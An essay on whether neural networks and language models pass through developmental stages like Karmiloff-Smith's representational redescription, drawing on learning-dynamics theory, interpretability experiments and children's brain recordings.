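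According to *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021), Karmiloff-Smith assumed that this process depends on experience, not age. She also assumed that mastering a skill leads a child to rework it, to understand it better rather than to correct mistakes.

Her best-known evidence comes from a study with Bärbel Inhelder in the 1970s, in which children aged about four to nine balanced blocks on a narrow support. Some blocks balanced at their middle, and others had extra weight at one end, sometimes hidden inside. The youngest children balanced most of them by moving each block until it felt right. Children of about six did worse because they placed every block at its middle, and when the weighted ones fell off, they put them aside as impossible to balance. Children of eight or nine succeeded again, now allowing for weight as well as length. Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the six-year-olds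 had turned their skill into an idea, that things balance in the middle, and kept it despite the evidence.

Karmiloff-Smith saw the same pattern in French, where "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". Children first use the phrase correctly. Some then say "un de mouchoir" when they mean exactly one, which is wrong but marks the difference. Later they drop the extra word and sound as they did at first, although in her view they now know that the phrase has two meanings.

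If networks pass through the stages described for children, they should learn a skill before they represent the same knowledge explicitly, and their performance should dip while the representation changes. The explicit representation should then be useful in other domains, and the ability to state the knowledge should come last.

### Do abilities change all at once?

Language models can't follow Piaget's sequence as he described it, because they start with text and never handle an object. We can still test his general claim that a new kind of reasoning appears across many subject areas at about the same time.

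The best candidate for such a stage in Kendiukhov (2025), *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, is a change that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022. They followed 34 transformers, and every one with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A measure of how much earlier text improves the models' predictions rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads, which continue patterns that have already occurred in the text, formed at the same time.

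The ability to copy patterns helps with almost any text, so acquiring it resembles a change across many subjects. But it is a single mechanism, and other abilities develop at different times. GPT-2 learned relative clauses later with some verbs than with others, although the same rule covers them all. If the model's reasoning about grammar had changed as a whole, it would have learned them with every verb at the same time.

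Some sudden changes may also come from the way researchers score the model. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the share of answers that are entirely correct goes from 11% to 35% to 90%, so the score jumps even though the model improves steadily. Kendiukhov reports that researchers disagree about how many of the jumps in language models come from scoring, since others have found sharp changes with continuous measures too. Psychologists who mark a child as passing or failing a task face the same problem.

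### Sudden steps from gradual learning

Even a real jump doesn't show that the learner has moved to a new stage of thinking. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) solved the equations for a network that learns in steps even though its data and learning rule never change. The network takes an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and predicts its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. It has one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions.

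As in Yang and colleagues' theory, the data break down into modes. One mode separates animals from plants, another separates birds from fish, and a third separates flowers from trees. Each has a strength s, which is larger if the mode accounts for more of the pattern of items and properties. If the network starts with a small amount a₀ of a mode, the amount it has learned after time t is

a(t) = s × e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

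where τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Suppose the animal–plant mode has a strength of 4, the bird–fish mode has a strength of 2, and both start at 0.01. The table measures time in units of τ.

| Time | Animal–plant mode (strength 4) | Bird–fish mode (strength 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 (0%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 0.48 (12%) | 0.07 (4%) |
| 0.75 | 2.01 (50%) | 0.18 (9%) |
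| 1 | 3.53 (88%) | 0.43 (22%) |
| 1.5 | 3.99 (100%) | 1.34 (67%) |
| 2 | 4.00 (100%) | 1.87 (94%) |

The animal–plant mode is half learned at 0.75 and the bird–fish mode at 1.32. As in Yang and colleagues' network, each mode hardly grows at first, then grows faster, and slows again once the network predicts the distinction well.

The steps become more distinct if the network starts with smaller weights. The animal–plant mode always takes about 0.55 units of time to go from 10% to 90%, but it takes longer to reach 10%. If both modes start at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the animal–plant mode reaches 10% at 1.05 instead of 0.47. It then reaches 90% at 1.6, before the bird–fish mode reaches 10% at 1.93. Someone who tested this network at intervals would see a long period without progress, a quick change, another period without progress and another quick change.

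A network with no hidden layer shows none of these stages. Its modes follow a(t) = s × (1 − e^(−t/τ)), apart from a small term for the starting weights, so both modes are half learned at the same time, t ≈ 0.69τ.

In this theory, broad categories separate before narrow ones only because they are stronger in the data. Saxe and colleagues show that they are stronger when items inherit their properties along a family tree, as animals and plants roughly do. With other data, a middle level such as "bird" can be strongest and separate first. This could help the theory explain why people learn names at that level faster than names for broader groups such as "animal". GPT-2's verb classes separated at least as early as the single verbs within them. That would fit the theory if the classes account for more of the text than the individual verbs do, but nobody has measured those strengths.

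Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, tested whether a transformer goes through similar steps. They trained a model with a single attention head on 92 sentences, such as "robin can fly", built from eight living things and four relations. In the first phase, the model predicted the missing word using only the word just before it, so after "can" it predicted common abilities such as "grow". In the second, slower phase, it learned to use the living thing too.

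They explain the two phases by the number of weight matrices on each route through the network. Information about "can" passes through two matrices to reach the output, and information about "robin" passes through four. The order of the phases therefore follows from the architecture and the sentences. The first phase resembles the early bigram phase in much larger models, but a model trained on 92 sentences is weak evidence about larger ones.

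### Can a network work on its own knowledge?

Saxe and colleagues' theory explains why a learner might change suddenly, but redescription is a claim about the form of knowledge. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith argued in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993) that ordinary networks never change the form of their knowledge. In their view, a network can use the knowledge in its weights to do a task but can't examine or modify that knowledge. They called this implicit knowledge "the endpoint of learning in a connectionist network" and the starting point for a child.

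One of the models they had in mind was McClelland's own. In the 1980s he trained a small network on problems with a balance scale, where weights sit at different distances from the centre. Like the children Siegler had studied, the network first used the number of weights and later also took distance into account. After a talk in 1987, Karmiloff-Smith told McClelland that he had explained children's implicit knowledge but left out the more important part.

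More than 30 years later, McClelland largely agrees with her. He accepts that standard networks do not explicitly represent or manipulate their own knowledge, but he describes an architecture that partly does. In this architecture, from his work with Andrew Lampinen, an intermediary network turns a pattern of activations into the weights of a second network. The pattern represents a skill, and because it consists of activations, another network can transform it. Lampinen trained a network to turn the pattern for winning a game into the pattern for losing it. After practice on some games, the network could do the same for other games.

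McClelland points out what is still missing. Lampinen set up the transformation, while a child starts the process herself.

An observer can decode information from a network's activations that the network can't use flexibly. In *From implicit learning to explicit representations*, Chaix-Eichel, Dagar and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a simulated robot around a figure-of-eight maze, alternating left and right turns. A classifier could predict the next turn from the network's activations with 100% accuracy, whereas two classifiers that used only the robot's sensors scored 57% and 43%. Yet the network couldn't produce any other sequence of turns. A second network could, but it had extra inputs that indicated each turn in advance, so it doesn't show how a network could form such a signal itself.

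Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, which lies between mere skill and explicit knowledge. She takes the term from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system tacitly knows a rule if no part of it states the rule but some internal structure causes the system to behave accordingly. One of her examples is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then mentioned the Brandenburg Gate when asked about walking to the tower.

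This edit shows that one stored fact can affect answers to many questions. But the researchers made the edit themselves, so it is not a case of a model reworking its own knowledge. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's claim therefore still seems right about a model's weights during ordinary training. It is less clearly right about activations, because each layer of a transformer can read and change what earlier layers have computed.

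### Does skill come before the explicit form?

Li and Webb's small-vocabulary networks are the closest parallel to this prediction, because they developed an abstract role only long after they had mastered the pattern task. Grokking follows the same order, since generalization jumps only after the network has fit its training data.

The later change has different causes in children and networks, though. Karmiloff-Smith thought that children examine a skill because they have mastered it. Gradient descent and the penalty on large weights can keep changing a network's representations after its accuracy levels off, without anything resembling reflection.

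Kendiukhov describes a similar sequence for facts that a model learns in further pretraining. The model quickly forms a rough circuit for the new fact, and after a turning point the circuit's layout stays nearly fixed while its computations become more efficient. The circuit therefore keeps changing after the model's initial success, but a more efficient circuit isn't necessarily a more explicit one.

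Other evidence goes against the prediction. Pythia formed a general representation of singular and plural subjects before it learned to choose the right verb form. A defender of redescription could answer that a representation isn't explicit just because a probe can read it, and the robot in the maze supports that answer. But the same standard weakens much of the evidence for the prediction, including grokking, where researchers mostly infer the new form from probes and the geometry of the weights.

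### Does performance dip?

Saxe and colleagues' network makes temporary errors that look like the second part of Karmiloff-Smith's pattern. Of the two animals in the data, the canary can fly and the salmon can't. When the network can tell animals from plants but not birds from fish, it predicts 0.5 for whether each can fly. Learning to tell birds from fish then raises the prediction to 1 for the canary and lowers it to 0 for the salmon.

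If the network learns everything broader than that distinction at the speed of the animal–plant mode in the table, its prediction that salmon fly rises to about 0.33 at time 1 and falls to 0.03 at time 2. The error grows for a while because the network reduces its total error over all items and properties, and a change that improves most predictions can make one worse. Saxe and colleagues relate such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a network with no hidden layer never makes such errors.

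This dip differs from the one in the block study. At the start, the network is right about salmon only because it predicts almost nothing about anything, whereas the youngest children could balance the blocks. The six-year-olds also kept to their idea even when the blocks fell, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights after every error. We therefore can't tell from a U-shaped curve whether a learner has redescribed its knowledge.

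A better test would start with items that a network has mastered, such as common irregular verbs, and check whether it later gets them wrong as a more general representation forms. None of the language model results discussed so far include such a test. The U-shaped curves in Belrose and colleagues' experiments show loss on artificial text, while the models' predictions of ordinary text kept improving.

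### Does one representation serve many uses?

Karmiloff-Smith studied this kind of flexibility by asking children to draw a house or a person that doesn't exist. Younger children mostly changed the size or shape of a part. Older children also added parts from other kinds of things, for example by giving a house wings. She took this to mean that older children could use pieces of their drawing routine outside it.

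For language models, the most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of a model's activations that the model could put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations at one token would change the last layer at that token and later ones, then averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Combined with the model's readout, this average turns any activation vector into a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The method, called the Jacobian lens, also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in each layer.

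They then swapped the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. If several parts of the model use the same representation, one swap should change all the answers, and in this example it did. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other way.

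A single representation can therefore serve several kinds of question, as the theory predicts for explicit knowledge. The family-tree experiments, in which a role's representation measured with one name also worked for other names, suggest the same. But these results come from trained models, so they don't show whether each representation first served one task and later spread to others. The questions were also all in text, a narrower range than Karmiloff-Smith had in mind.

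### Can a model put its knowledge into words?

The same study includes a good test of the difference between using information and being able to report it. A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines has to track how many characters are in each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and varied only the request.

When the model continued the text, the lens's lists contained almost no number words, although the model broke its lines in about the right place. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked about the line length, numbers appeared in the lists, and in one example the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

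The model therefore seems to have a count that its line-breaking procedure uses and, when a question calls for it, a version that it can report and reason with. This resembles the difference between Karmiloff-Smith's implicit level and E3. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, had a similar selective effect. The model's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero, while its judgments of a text's sentiment were almost unaffected.

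The study gives less support to the levels in between, where knowledge is explicit but the learner can't express it. The researchers built a representation of each unstated intermediate step, such as "spider" in a question about the number of legs on an animal that spins webs. They split it into a part made of word directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the first part for that of another concept changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in 6% when they kept the swap from altering the word directions.

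So the model could put into words most of the concepts it could use in reasoning. The method may partly explain this, because the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, such as "spider". A concept with no word of its own would be a better candidate for E1 or E2.

The experiments also don't test the order that redescription predicts. The count becomes reportable within a single prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed, whereas a child's redescription is a lasting change. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the same model after post-training, the later training that turns it into an assistant. According to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the base model already had this reportable set of representations. The set must therefore have formed during pretraining,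 but we don't know whether it formed after the skills it describes.

A learner can also talk about a skill without describing it correctly. Dehaene and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. The model had probably learned the explanation from text in which people describe addition. Training data contain statements of grammatical rules as well as examples of them, so a model could learn to state a rule before it can follow it, or learn the two separately. Children also hear explanations from adults, but Karmiloff-Smith's theory concerns knowledge that children work out from their own skill.

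Researchers could test the order of the stages by inventing a grammatical rule and training a model on sentences that follow the rule but never mention it. At each saved checkpoint, they would test whether the model follows the rule, whether swapping its representation of the rule changes its behavior on other tasks, and whether it can state the rule. Redescription predicts that the three abilities appear in that order.

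### Recordings from children's brains

Researchers can also compare networks with children without relying on explanations from either. *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 46 children, teenagers and adults who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. The participants, some aged two to five, listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. The researchers then tested how well speech features and language-model representations matched the activity at more than 7,400 electrodes.

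The youngest children already showed activity related to speech sounds in a part of the brain that processes hearing. Only older participants showed slower activity related to whole words, in areas that combine information from several sources. The language models changed in a similar way with training, acquiring representations that the researchers could detect only in adult brains.

This is weaker evidence for shared stages than it may seem. Children and models both start without knowledge of words and end with it, so their later states will tend to match even if they learned in different orders. Training also increases the number of dimensions in which a model's middle layers vary, and in Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello's study, layers with more dimensions generally matched adult brain activity better. A better match after training could therefore reflect a richer set of features to fit with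 rather than a shared order of learning.

The evidence also has practical limits. The younger and older participants were different people, and doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons. Children and networks also differ greatly in experience. The first Pythia checkpoint in Bayazit and colleagues' study had already been trained on 128 million tokens, probably more words than most children hear in their first five years.

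Matching stages would produce a crossover, in which an early checkpoint fits a four-year-old's brain recordings better than the finished model does, and the finished model fits an adult's better. If the finished model fits best at every age, the comparison shows that trained models better describe brains that process language, but not that the models passed through a child's intermediate states. Even a crossover would be weak evidence of redescription unless the recordings also separated children who can use a rule from those who can explain it.
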